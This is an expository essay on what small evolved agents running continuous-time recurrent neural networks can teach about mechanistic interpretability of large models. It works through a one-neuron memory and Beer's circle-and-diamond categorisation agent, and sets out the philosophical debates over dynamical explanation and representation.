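# What small evolved agents can teach about interpreting large neural networks

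## What evolved agents are and what it means to interpret a network

An evolved agent is a simulated body with sensors, motors and a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm sets the network's parameters by repeatedly keeping the agents that behave well and varying them. Some of these networks have only about a dozen neurons, and researchers have worked through the equations of a few to explain how they produce the agent's behaviour.

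A large model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has millions to trillions of parameters. Gradient descent sets them by repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on its training data. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out.

Nobody designed the mechanisms inside evolved agents or large neural networks. A program searched for parameters that worked, and people have to find out afterwards why they work. This is far easier with a dozen neurons, but researchers disagree about how much of what they learn from such small networks carries over to large models.

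### How researchers evolve an agent

Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* for evolving robot controllers because they expected design by hand to become too difficult. The parts of a controller affect one another inside the robot and through the world. For example, one part may turn the robot and change what another part senses. The number of possible interactions can grow much faster than the number of parts. A designer has to foresee these interactions, while an evolutionary search needs only a score for the robot's behaviour.

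The researcher fixes the body, the sensors and usually the number of neurons. A program then creates a population of networks with random parameters. Each network controls the body for a set of trials and receives a score. The program makes more offspring from networks with high scores. It copies their parameters, alters some of the copies by small random amounts (mutation) and in some versions mixes the parameters of two parents. The offspring go through the same trials, and the cycle repeats.

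*CTRNN Parameter Space* (2006), an account of a summer project with the cognitive scientist Randall Beer at Indiana University, describes networks evolved to control a simulated insect. Each network's score is the distance the insect crawls. The first networks are random and swing the legs to no effect. After thousands of generations, the networks coordinate a smooth walk, although nobody wrote a rule for which leg moves when.

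The score measures only what the agent does, not how it does it. Cliff and colleagues evolved simulated robots that steered reliably by vision under scores that did not explicitly require them to monitor visual input. The researchers also kept the building blocks as simple as they could, because the vocabulary of a high-level programming language would have brought the designer's prejudices into the search. They did not require a controller to divide into perception, planning and action, or into one module for each behaviour, so evolution could produce either division or neither. The parts of such a controller therefore may not match familiar functions.

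Many evolutionary searches fail to produce a good agent. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) evolved agents to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, scoring them only on their horizontal distance from the object at the end of its fall. Seven of his fourteen runs passed an average score of 90%, and he analysed the best agent. The reasons searches fail are poorly understood, according to *CTRNN Parameter Space*, but one clear obstacle is that in some regions of the space of possible networks every neuron settles at a constant value, which cannot produce walking. The agents in the literature are therefore those that a search succeeded in producing and a researcher then chose to study. A single analysed agent is good evidence that a mechanism is possible, but only weak evidence of what evolution usually produces.

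### The equation that governs the network

Beer's agents run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that the connections include feedback, and "continuous-time" means that the neurons' states change smoothly and not in jumps. For neuron $i$ in a network of $N$ neurons the equation is

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

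- $s_i$ is the state of the neuron, and $ds_i/dt$ is the rate at which it changes.
- $\tau_i$ is the time constant. A neuron with a large time constant changes slowly.
- $-s_i$ is a leak, which pulls the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it.
- $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. A positive value excites and a negative one inhibits. A neuron can also connect to itself.
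- $\theta_j$ is the bias of neuron $j$, which shifts the level at which that neuron becomes active.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into an output between 0 and 1.
- $I_i$ is input from outside the network, for example from a sensor.

Evolution sets the time constants, connection strengths and biases. Beer (2021) notes in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that neuroscientists most often interpret the output of such a neuron as the average firing rate of a nerve cell. He also points out that CTRNNs can approximate any dynamics. We therefore learn very little about an agent's behavior from knowing that it runs on a CTRNN, because the behavior depends on the parameters.

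A computer solves the equation in small time steps. *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2021) gives the Euler method for these networks. At each step, the program calculates the current rate of change, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result to the current state. If the steps are short enough, anyone can compute what a given network will do from a given starting state.

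Such a network is a dynamical system, which means it has a set of possible states and a rule that determines later states from the current one. The state is the list of all the values $s_1, \dots, s_N$ at one moment. An equilibrium is a state in which every rate of change is zero, so the network stays there unless something disturbs it. If the network also returns after a small disturbance, the equilibrium is stable. A stable equilibrium is an attractor, a state or set of states that the system moves towards and stays in. An attractor can also be a cycle, which two neurons are enough to produce. The path that the system follows before it settles is a transient. A moving agent may spend most of its life in transients, because its sensor input keeps changing and this shifts the attractor before the network reaches it.

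A bifurcation is a sudden change in the set of equilibria or cycles as an input or parameter varies smoothly. In a saddle-node bifurcation, two equilibria appear together, or meet and vanish. In a Hopf bifurcation, an equilibrium gains or loses stability, and a cycle appears or disappears.

### A memory made of one neuron

Take a single neuron with a time constant of 1, a self-connection of 8 and a bias of −4. Its equation is

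$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -s + 8\,\sigma(s-4) + I$$

With no input, the neuron is at equilibrium when the leak and the self-excitation cancel, so that $s = 8\sigma(s-4)$. This happens at three values of $s$, about 0.17, exactly 4 and about 7.83. At $s = 4$, both sides equal 4 because $\sigma(0)$ is one half. This equilibrium is unstable. At $s = 4.1$ the self-excitation is about 4.2, which exceeds the leak of 4.1, so the state keeps rising. At 3.9 the self-excitation is about 3.8, so the state falls. The other two equilibria are stable, because the state returns to them after a small push. The neuron's output is about 0.02 in the lower stable state and 0.98 in the upper one, so the neuron is in effect either off or on.

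If the neuron starts at its lower equilibrium, a steady input of 0.5 raises its resting value from 0.17 to about 0.82, and the state slides back when the input ends. A stronger input brings the lower equilibrium and the unstable one closer together. At an input of about 1.07 they meet, near $s = 2.24$, and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Above that input, only the upper equilibrium remains, so the state climbs to it. When the input ends, the lower equilibrium reappears, but the state is now above 4 and settles at 7.83. An input below about −1.07 switches the neuron back down in the same way.

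The two thresholds follow from the slope of $\sigma$. Equilibria merge where the self-excitation rises exactly as fast as the leak, which means $8\sigma' = 1$. Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, the output at that point is about 0.146 or 0.854. The matching states are 2.24 and 5.76, and the input that holds the neuron there, $I = s - 8\sigma(s-4)$, comes to +1.07 or −1.07. Beer solves the general case for a self-connection $w$. He counts a steady input as part of the bias, and finds that the bifurcations lie at

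$$\theta = \ln\frac{w-2\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2} - \frac{w\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2}$$

For $w = 8$ this gives −5.07 and −2.93. The bias of −4 lies halfway between them, 1.07 from each. The formula has two solutions only when $w$ is greater than 4. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter, so when $w$ is less than 4, the leak always increases faster with the neuron's state than the input from its self-connection does. The neuron then has a single equilibrium and no memory.

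A strong input also has to last long enough. Starting from 0.17, the state takes about three time units to pass 4 under an input of 2. If the input stops after one time unit, the state reaches only about 1.6 and then falls back. The neuron's activity therefore records the last input that was both strong enough and long enough, with no other storage.

Real nerve cells may not behave so simply. The bounded function $\sigma$ limits how strongly a CTRNN neuron can excite itself, but a spiking cell that excites itself might be expected to fire faster and faster. Standard models of working memory therefore use populations of neurons in which inhibition finely balances excitation. *A dynamical memory with only one spiking neuron* (2025) argues instead that a single spiking cell can hold a persistent state.

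### The vocabulary for large models

People who study large models start from activations, the values that a network's units take for a particular input. Activations are the counterpart of the neuron states above. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input, such as the language of a text. A feature generally does not correspond to a single neuron. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

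One reason for the mismatch is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. The activity of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and three features as arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the point lies along its arrow. The activity measures 1 along that arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, and a simple threshold removes the negative values. Three features thus fit into two neurons, and at least one neuron responds to several unrelated things. When two features occur together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition suits features that seldom coincide. The company Anthropic used models of 2 to 40 neurons to study when networks adopt superposition. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in defence of tiny models, cites this work as an example of what such models have contributed.

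A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The evidence for such claims comes largely from decoding and lesions. Decoding means predicting some outside variable from the network's internal activity, often with a small trained classifier called a probe. Lesioning means removing or silencing a part to see what changes, and is usually called ablation in machine learning.

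Suppose the memory neuron is part of an agent. An observer can decode from its state whether the last strong input was positive or negative, even if the neuron's output has no effect on what the agent does. Decoding alone therefore doesn't show that the state is a representation. A representation must carry information about something, and the system must use it because it carries that information. A lesion can help test whether the system uses the state. If silencing the neuron changes what the agent does, its activity mattered to the behaviour. A finer lesion that cuts only the self-connection leaves $ds/dt = -s + I$. The state then follows the input and drifts back to zero once the input ends, so the memory depended on that connection. This inference is easy with a single neuron because we can check it against the equation.

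### Knowing the equations and understanding the system

A person can know every equation of a system and still not understand how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that researchers are in this position with large models. They have the exact weights, can compute the output for any input and can intervene at any point as precisely as they like, but they cannot say how the model performs most of its tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this to the networks being grown rather than built.

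An evolved agent starts out the same way. When the search ends, the researcher has all the equations but no account of the mechanism. The engineers who design a microprocessor, by contrast, know both its wiring and what each part is for. Knowing what the parts are for gives them a known answer, meaning a correct account of how the system works that does not depend on the method being tested. For an evolved agent, researchers have to work out the known answer through analysis.

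Small size helps with that analysis, but even two or three neurons are hard to analyze completely. Beer could draw the complete map of a one-neuron CTRNN, which has two parameters once the time constant is fixed. With two neurons there are six parameters, and one of the bifurcation conditions leads to a sixth-order polynomial whose roots generally have to be found numerically. With three neurons there are twelve, and some of the solutions are too long for him to print. All of this is for networks with steady inputs, without a body or a moving object to account for.

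Someone understands the memory neuron if they can connect three levels of analysis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the vision scientist David Marr. The implementation level is the neuron's differential equation. The algorithmic level is a pair of stable states with a threshold for switching in each direction. The computational level is the task of keeping a record of the last strong input.

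They also expect more from an explanation than correct outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own. An explanation with the wrong steps can match the network in every test and still fail under new conditions. For example, a program could store one bit, setting it to "on" whenever the input rises above 1.07 and to "off" whenever the input falls below −1.07. The program would agree with the memory neuron on every input that lasted long enough, but it would be wrong about brief ones, where the neuron's state starts to climb and then falls back.

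It is an open question whether large models have mechanisms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the belief that they do. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

### Two uses of a small system

Evolved agents are a kind of toy model. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defines toy models as deliberately simplified models that keep only a system's essential features to explore specific theoretical questions. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) observe in *Milking a spherical cow* that neuroscience has tended to favour models grounded in data that make specific, testable predictions. Toy models have other uses, and two of them matter for interpretability.

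Researchers can check a method by applying it to a small system with a known answer and comparing the results. They cannot do this with a large model, because nobody knows the answer. The Transmitter essay adds that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to imagine why the problem would vanish at scale. But a method that succeeds on ten neurons may still fail on ten billion, and the essay grants that some phenomena appear only in large networks.

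A small system can also show what mechanisms can look like. The memory neuron is enough to show that memory doesn't need a separate store, but we can't infer from one case how common such mechanisms are in brains or large models.

Using evolved agents to check an interpretability method requires a known answer that can be trusted and a method that applies to both small and large networks. The networks' mechanisms don't have to closely resemble each other. Resemblance matters a great deal, however, when someone argues that a large model probably works as an evolved agent does. An objection to one of these uses may therefore not apply to the other.

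### Four views of what small systems can teach

The dynamical view holds that a proper explanation covers the agent's network, body and surroundings as one system that unfolds in time, and that looking for representations inside the network may be a mistake. The representational view holds that the internal states of evolved agents can carry content that researchers can measure, so it makes sense to look for such content in large models too. Supporters of the known-answer view value small or fully documented systems mainly for testing methods, as when two researchers tried neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. The sceptical view is that studying an agent and a world that researchers invented may teach us nothing about large models.

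## The dynamical view: explain the whole agent and its surroundings

The most detailed case for the dynamical view is Beer's analysis of the agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer chose the task as an example of minimally cognitive behaviour, his term for the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. This task raises the question of how an agent sorts a continuous range of things into distinct classes. Psychologists call this categorical perception, and people do it when they hear smoothly varying speech sounds as one consonant or another.

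Beer thought the debate about dynamics in cognitive science relied too much on competing intuitions, so he offered the agent as a concrete case that both sides could examine. He did not intend it as a serious model of how people or animals categorise.

### The agent and its task

The agent has a round body, 30 units across, and moves left and right while objects fall towards it at a constant speed of 3. Each object starts up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The objects are circles 30 units across and diamonds with sides of 30, which measure about 42.4 from corner to corner. The agent senses them only through seven rays, which fan out from its body over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the sensory neuron for that ray receives an input that grows as the object gets closer.

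The seven sensory neurons (numbered 1 to 7) connect to five interneurons (8 to 12), which also connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons (13 and 14), which push in opposite directions. If $x$ is the horizontal position of the object relative to the agent's midline, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,\big(\sigma(s_{13}+\theta_{13}) - \sigma(s_{14}+\theta_{14})\big)$$

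Each motor neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the horizontal speed never exceeds 5. The object's height $y$ follows $dy/dt = -3$. The fourteen neurons and the two positions give sixteen equations. They form a loop because the agent's movement changes $x$, which alters what the rays meet, and the rays' input changes the neurons that move the agent.

The left and right halves of the network are mirror images. If a diamond starts exactly above the agent, both halves receive the same input, the two motor neurons produce the same output, and the velocity is zero. The agent stays still and catches a diamond it should avoid. Evolution could not remove this error by adjusting the parameters, because Beer had fixed the symmetry in advance.

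After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials that the search used for evaluation. On 10,000 trials with random starting positions, it scored 97.08%. It fails in very narrow bands near the midline for both shapes. For circles, it also fails in two broader bands between the starting positions that the search tested.

### How the agent behaves

The agent first centres the object in its field of view, then scans from side to side beneath it. For a circle, the scans shrink until the agent stops underneath, while for a diamond the agent finally makes a large movement away. The two paths are similar until the second reversal, when the agent turns back towards a circle but only pauses for a diamond before moving further off. Beer thinks scanning probably magnifies the small differences between the shapes, which would be hard to tell apart using a single early snapshot of seven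 readings.

He also held objects still at various heights above the agent. At 200 and 175 units, the agent centred any object that was slightly off to one side. Between 150 and 100 it kept scanning, and it scanned diamonds faster than circles. At 75 it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, but at 50 it centred the diamond and avoided the circle. The network therefore contains no simple link from "circle" to "approach". The agent succeeds in normal trials only because its earlier movements have put it under the circle or well away from the diamond before the object gets that low.

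To test for categorical perception, Beer built hybrid shapes. If $R_C$ and $R_D$ are the distances from the centre to the edge of the circle and the diamond in a given direction, the hybrid has its edge at

$$R_H = (1-\alpha)\,R_C + \alpha\,R_D$$

so $\alpha = 0$ gives a circle and $\alpha = 1$ a diamond. Beer ran 1,000 trials for each value of $\alpha$. The agent caught shapes close to the circle and avoided most others, and it switched fairly sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. It also treated two neighbouring shapes most differently when they lay on either side of that boundary. Sharp labelling and better discrimination across a boundary are the two defining marks of categorical perception. There was one oddity. Around $\alpha = 0.85$, where the shapes are nearly diamonds, the agent again caught many of them. The search had scored it only on pure circles and diamonds, so mistakes in between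 are no surprise, but this one later helped Beer to work out the mechanism.

Beer then tested which property of the object mattered. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only in the diamond's corners, three of which the agent can see. He tried all eight combinations of these three corners. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference. This suggested that the agent responds mainly to width. Beer checked this with horizontal lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds of varying width, which all gave similar curves. The category boundary fell at a width of 33.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the odd peak at 40.3. These figures fit the hybrid shapes well, since a hybrid with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 is about 33.7 units wide and one with an $\alpha$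 of 0.85 about 40.6. The boundary also shifted slightly with the type of shape, so the agent is somewhat sensitive to how far an object sticks out towards it.

Beer also tested when the agent decides whether to catch or avoid an object. He replaced a circle with a diamond, or a diamond with a circle, at a chosen time during the fall and recorded whether the agent still acted as if the original object were there. If the agent decided at a single moment, swaps before that moment should change the outcome and later swaps should not. Instead, the agent's commitment came and went. With a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it first centred the object and largely committed to catching during the first scan. During later scans it was uncommitted again, except when it reversed direction. It became largely committed for good only around the final reversal. Beer concludes that it makes little sense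 to speak of a decision that comes before the behaviour expressing it. Someone looking for the point in this network's activity where the agent chooses between catching and avoiding would therefore not find one.

### The paths of the whole system

Beer explains this behaviour at three levels. He describes the paths that the whole system follows, then works out how the agent and its environment produce these paths together, and finally explains how the agent's neurons produce its contribution.

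We cannot draw a path through sixteen dimensions, so Beer tried various projections and found that the clearest was a plot of $x$, $y$ and the output of interneuron 9. This plot combines the object's height, the body's position relative to the object and the activity of one neuron. Each trial is a curve in this space. The object never stops falling, so the curve has no attractor to settle on and the entire behaviour is a transient.

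The curves from the 24 trials gather into two bundles, depending mainly on the side where the object started. The bundles wind round each other and cross as the agent scans back and forth. With a circle, they cross three times, then merge on the midline where they would have crossed a fourth time. They stay there, so the agent remains under the circle and catches it. As the object gets wider, these events happen earlier in the fall and the bundles unwind. More and more curves miss the merger and spread outwards, until the agent avoids the object from nearly every starting position. This change from catching to avoiding is the category boundary. As the object widens further, the bundles begin to merge at their third crossing, which produces the odd peak near 0.85.

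If the unwinding continued, the bundles for still wider objects should merge at the second crossing and later at the first. Beer therefore predicted two more peaks of catching for objects wider than any the agent had met during evolution. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both peaks.

| Width of object | What the two bundles do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the circle) | merge at the fourth crossing | catches |
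| about 36 | spread out without merging | mostly avoids |
| about 40 | merge at the third crossing | often catches (the odd peak) |
| 42.4 (the normal diamond) | cross twice and spread out | avoids |
| about 47.7 to 54.5 | merge at the second crossing | often catches (predicted) |
| about 55 | have unwound past the second crossing | mostly avoids |
| from about 59 | merge at the first crossing | catches more and more (predicted) |

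The prediction is good evidence for the account. An observer who knew only that the agent avoids wide objects would have expected it to avoid even wider ones. Beer used the winding bundles to predict the opposite at particular crossings, and the agent behaved as he predicted. He grants, however, that one could call this level mostly descriptive, because it describes the shape of the paths but doesn't explain why they have that shape.

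### Velocity fields and the network's lag

To find out why, Beer separated the agent from its environment and asked how each affects the other. If an object is held still at one point in the agent's field of view, the sensory input is constant. The network then settles into a stable equilibrium, because it has no cycles under constant input, and the motor neurons produce a fixed horizontal velocity. Beer calculated this velocity for every point in the field of view and mapped the results as the steady-state velocity field, with one map for circles and another for diamonds.

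In the map's centring regions, the agent would move to bring the object towards the midline. In avoidance regions, it would move so that the object shifts away from the midline, and in still regions its velocity would be zero. At some points the network has more than one stable equilibrium, like the one-neuron memory described earlier, so the agent's velocity depends on what happened before. The borders between regions are mostly straight lines marking the positions where the edge of the object just touches a ray.

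In a real trial the object keeps moving. The network is always heading for the equilibrium for the object's current position, but that position changes before the network gets there. Beer calls this lag a kind of neuronal inertia. An object that starts on the left lies in a centring region, so the agent begins to bring it towards the middle. When the object reaches the midline, the neurons are still responding to where it was, and the agent overshoots. The object is now in the centring region on the other side, so the agent eventually turns back. The scanning consists entirely of this overshooting and turning back, and no part of the network generates a rhythm for it. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants to reduce the lag, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

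A circle overshoots and turns back until it enters a still region on the midline with too little momentum to leave. For a diamond, the avoidance regions in the lower half of the map are much larger and reach higher. They push the diamond outwards after the first scan, so it spends too little time in the still region for the agent to stop. At the second reversal, a circle passes only through centring regions, but a diamond also passes through the top of an avoidance region, which makes the agent pause instead of turning back.

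The geometry of the rays explains why width matters so much. The upper still region lies where the object crosses the central five rays. An object of width $w$ has its side corners at a distance of $w/2$ from its centre, so a corner touches ray $i$, with slope $m_i$, when

$$y = m_i\left(x \pm \frac{w}{2}\right)$$

On the midline $x$ is zero, so the top of the still region is at $y = m_6 w/2$. If the seven rays are evenly spaced, ray 6 lies 10 degrees from the vertical and has a slope of about 5.7. Each extra unit of width then raises the region by about 2.8 units, so a wider object's path meets the region at an earlier crossing of the midline.

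Beer turned this into numbers. At a width of 30, the fourth crossing lies about 13.6 units below the top of the still region. He assumed that each of the other peaks would begin when its own crossing, at height $y_k$, was equally far below the top, which gives

$$w_k = \frac{2\,(y_k + 13.6)}{m_6}$$

The widths Beer obtained for the three extra peaks were fairly accurate. A peak ends when the avoidance region around the lower part of the still region grows large enough to push the object away before it can enter the still region. For very wide objects, another still region at the bottom of the map becomes too big for any path to miss, so the last rise in catching doesn't end. The maps also contain avoidance regions at the far left and right, so Beer predicted that the agent would avoid any object that started far enough to the side. The agent did this for both shapes.

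The maps alone can't explain every outcome, because some objects enter the still region and leave it again. Beer compared a circle the agent caught, a circle it wrongly avoided, a diamond it rightly avoided and a diamond it wrongly caught. All four passed through the still region, where the equilibrium has zero velocity, and the agent would have stopped each time if the object had stayed there long enough. The network reached the equilibrium in time only in the two catches. The wrongly avoided circle followed nearly the same course as the caught one, but the network was in a slightly different state when the object entered the region, which produced a larger movement that carried the object out. The outcome therefore depended on the network's recent history as well as what it was sensing.

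This result matters for anyone who interprets a network by listing the inputs each unit responds to. Such a list resembles the steady-state map, since it gives the response to each input in isolation. The map is necessary to explain Beer's agent, but it would predict the same outcome for all four objects.

### The neurons behind the fields

The last level explains the map. The interneurons form two mirror pairs, 8 with 12 and 9 with 11, and interneuron 10 is unpaired. Beer first considered only the connections from the sensory neurons. With these alone, interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side. When an object crosses the central five rays, or all seven, inhibition outweighs excitation in all four, so they fall silent. This creates the still regions that trap circles.

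He then added the connections among the interneurons. Interneurons 8 and 12 excite themselves, which strengthens their responses, and they inhibit 11 and 9. Mutual inhibition also gives the network several possible equilibria in some positions. In the centre, for example, 8 and 12 suppress each other, so whichever is already active tends to stay active.

Finally, he followed the connections to the motor neurons. Each of the four interneurons excites the motor neuron on the opposite side and inhibits the one on its own side, so it moves the agent away from that side. Beer calculated a separate velocity field for each interneuron and added the four together. The sum closely resembled the field of the whole network, but it could not match exactly because $\sigma$ is not linear, so the effect of two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

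The neurons' activity over time explains how a scan ends in a catch. Usually only one interneuron is active at a time. For circles that start on the right, the order is 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. Interneuron 9 drives the left-to-right scans. Sensory neurons 1, 2 and 4 excite it. When the object has passed into the right half of the field of view, sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it and the movement ends. On the last scan, interneuron 9 switches off early because interneuron 12 becomes active as the object nears the midline and inhibits it. Interneuron 12 also drives the motor neurons in the opposite direction.

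If this is right, the agent should fail to stop when interneuron 12 cannot inhibit interneuron 9 at that point. Beer cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object entered the still region on the final scan. Interneuron 9 then stayed active as long as it had on earlier scans, and the agent moved past the object and ended up avoiding circles. Its movement closely resembled its normal avoidance of a diamond, but came one scan later.

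Beer removed one connection at one moment and predicted the specific error that would follow. This is a much stricter test than permanently removing a part and observing that performance drops, because many wrong accounts would also predict some drop.

Beer's treatment of interneuron 10 is less satisfying. He expected this neuron to stay off most of the time and play no significant part, because it has a high threshold, inhibits itself and receives strong inhibition or very little excitation from the sensors. When he removed it, the score for avoiding diamonds over 1,000 trials hardly changed, falling from 99.38% to 99.18%. The score for catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%, which more than doubled the shortfall from a perfect score. Beer attributes this drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, and he leaves the neuron out of the rest of the analysis. His account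 of the other four interneurons explains how the agent usually catches a circle, but it is incomplete for the trials in which interneuron 10 makes the difference.

### Does the behaviour belong to the coupled system?

Beer concludes that the agent's behaviour is a property of the coupled system, not of any one part. In his view, the distinction between circles and diamonds develops over time, as the object falls, the agent moves and small differences accumulate. The network does not make the distinction by itself. Evolution altered only the network's parameters, but it selected them based on the distance between agent and object at the end of a trial, which depends on all the parts.

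Philosophers have disagreed about what kind of explanation this is. According to Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, most of them took dynamical explanations to work by deducing a phenomenon from a general law. Their standard example was a model of people who wag both index fingers. With $\phi$ as the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

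where a larger $b/a$ corresponds to slower movement. The state $\phi = 0$, with the fingers in phase, is always stable. At $\phi = 180$ degrees the fingers alternate, and the slope of the right-hand side there is $a - 4b$, so this state is stable only when $b/a$ exceeds one quarter. The model correctly predicts that people who speed up the alternating movement will suddenly switch to the other pattern. It says nothing, though, about the nerves and muscles that make the equation true, and critics object that it merely describes the behaviour.

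Zednik argues that Beer's explanation is different because it describes a mechanism with two working parts, the embodied network and the environment. Beer describes how each affects the other and how they are organised in time. He then explains the network's behaviour by its neurons, just as biologists explain an organ by its cells. Adding up the velocity fields of the interneurons gives the field of the whole network, but scanning also requires the object to move through the field, so part of the mechanism lies outside the agent.

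This conclusion faces two objections. The philosopher William Bechtel holds that for mental phenomena the mechanism is in the mind or brain, and the environment only supplies conditions for it to work. Zednik replies with a criterion from the philosopher Carl Craver, which places within a mechanism everything relevant to the phenomenon under study. By that criterion, the mechanism that converts sensory input into motor output is inside the agent, while the mechanism for scanning extends into the environment. The second objection is that when two parts continuously affect each other, nobody can say what either contributes. Zednik answers that Beer did so. The velocity field gives the network's tendency at each position, though not its exact course, and changes to the field have the expected effects on catching and avoiding.

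A harder challenge is that being connected to something does not make it part of you. A thermometer responds to the weather, but the weather is not part of the thermometer. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) tries to answer this challenge with two simulated agents that move around and hear each other. It looks for a property that an agent's network could not have by itself, and settles on chaos, irregular motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. A smooth system with fewer than three variables cannot be chaotic unless something drives it. The paper reports that, once the agents are coupled, their neural dynamics have formal properties that the same networks cannot have in isolation. It also counts a process as part of a system only if the process both affects and depends on some other process in the system. This rule excludes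 an outside signal that drives a network into chaos but that the network cannot influence.

By this criterion, Beer's environment is only partly inside the system. The agent's movements affect the object's horizontal position relative to the agent but not its height, since the object falls at the same speed whatever the agent does. The case for a coupled system rests on the horizontal loop, which is also where the scanning occurs.

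Researchers can still study the network separately. Beer had to do so to explain the winding bundles, holding the object still and calculating the equilibria. But the dynamical view requires researchers to then put the network back into the loop. A language model is also in a loop when it writes text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Recording its activations on a fixed text is comparable to holding Beer's object still. The comparison is loose, since a language model completes its calculation for each step before the next input arrives, while Beer's network never has time to settle.

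### Why internal state is not yet representation

The usual explanation of flexible behaviour is that an agent has internal representations, which stand in for things in the world. This idea helped cognitive science move beyond behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour by stimulus and response. With representations, an agent can plan and remember instead of only reacting to its current input, because it can act on things that aren't present.

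Beer argues that such behaviour requires only internal state. Any system with internal state can respond to the same situation in different ways, depending on what happened to it before. It can begin a sequence of actions without a trigger, continue it without feedback and prepare for events that have not happened yet. If its internal state changes slowly enough compared with its surroundings, it will generally do more than react. All physical systems have internal states, however, so few people would call every internal state a representation. Non-reactive behaviour is therefore not evidence of representation, and a researcher who claims that a state represents something needs other evidence.

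He also points out that different stimuli can put an agent in the same internal state. That state therefore doesn't correspond to a single outside event, and the agent's next movements also depend on its body and surroundings. For the same reason, he prefers to think of perception as a disturbance that changes the course of a system already in motion. Sensory input can influence the network's next state, but it generally can't put the network into a state reserved for a particular stimulus.

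Beer's findings also challenge the assumption that each part of a cognitive system will have a meaning we can recognise. Because we describe the task as a decision to approach circles and avoid diamonds, we expect to find parts of the agent that correspond to circles, corners and the decision. Beer found no detectors for circles or corners and no straightforward sign of a decision in the neurons. The agent is sensitive to width, but he saw no evidence that any combination of interneurons served to represent it. The same interneurons are active at several points in a trial, for both shapes. In his account, the significance of their activity lies in how it changes the agent's movement and its sensitivity to later input.

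Beer doesn't think the agent's mistakes reveal a faulty representation. He compares categorisation to juggling, which a badly timed throw can ruin even though no part of the juggler misrepresents the ball. Similarly, when the agent wrongly avoids a circle, its internal state is no longer coordinated with the object. He applies the same reasoning to lesions. If disturbing a neuron causes an error, the neuron helped produce the behaviour, but it didn't necessarily represent anything, so a lesion can supply only part of the evidence for a representation.

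The argument is weakest where it moves from finding no evidence of representations to suggesting that there may be none. Beer examined how the neurons responded and how they affected movement, but he did not measure how much information about width their joint activity carried or test whether the agent used it. Zednik notes that other researchers have since looked for representations in the same agent. The task also makes the absence of representations easier to believe, because the object is always in view and the agent has little need to represent it. Beer accepts that this criticism has some truth, but he replies that even here the object alone does not determine what the agent does. He also mentions further work on tasks that require short-term memory and selective attention.

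He does not claim to have refuted representation, because he considers the word too flexible for any single case to do that. But he insists that it keep a definite meaning. If "representation" means only an internal state that correlates with something outside, then the claim that minds use representations excludes almost nothing and loses its empirical force. He is willing to use the word if researchers can reliably identify internal states that stand in for an agent's goals and surroundings. Opinion was divided in the commentaries published with the paper. Shimon Edelman's is titled "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations".

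Beer's later statements leave more room for other kinds of analysis. In the talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, he treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses for looking at the same system, and no longer asks which approach is right. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he adds that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Describing a system with sixteen coupled equations is therefore not evidence against representation, and any such evidence has to come from what a particular analysis finds.

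### Frictionless brains

Beer defends his use of an invented agent by comparing it to Galileo's frictionless planes. No real surface is frictionless, but imagining one let physicists see that force determines acceleration, not velocity, and then treat friction as one more force. Beer wants "frictionless brains" to do the same for the study of behaviour. Studying a real animal in this way would have meant measuring and controlling much of its nervous system together with its body and surroundings, which was beyond the experimental methods of the time. Even with the data, he argues, scientists would have lacked the concepts and mathematics to make sense of them. A highly realistic model would not help much either, because it is often as hard to understand as the animal.

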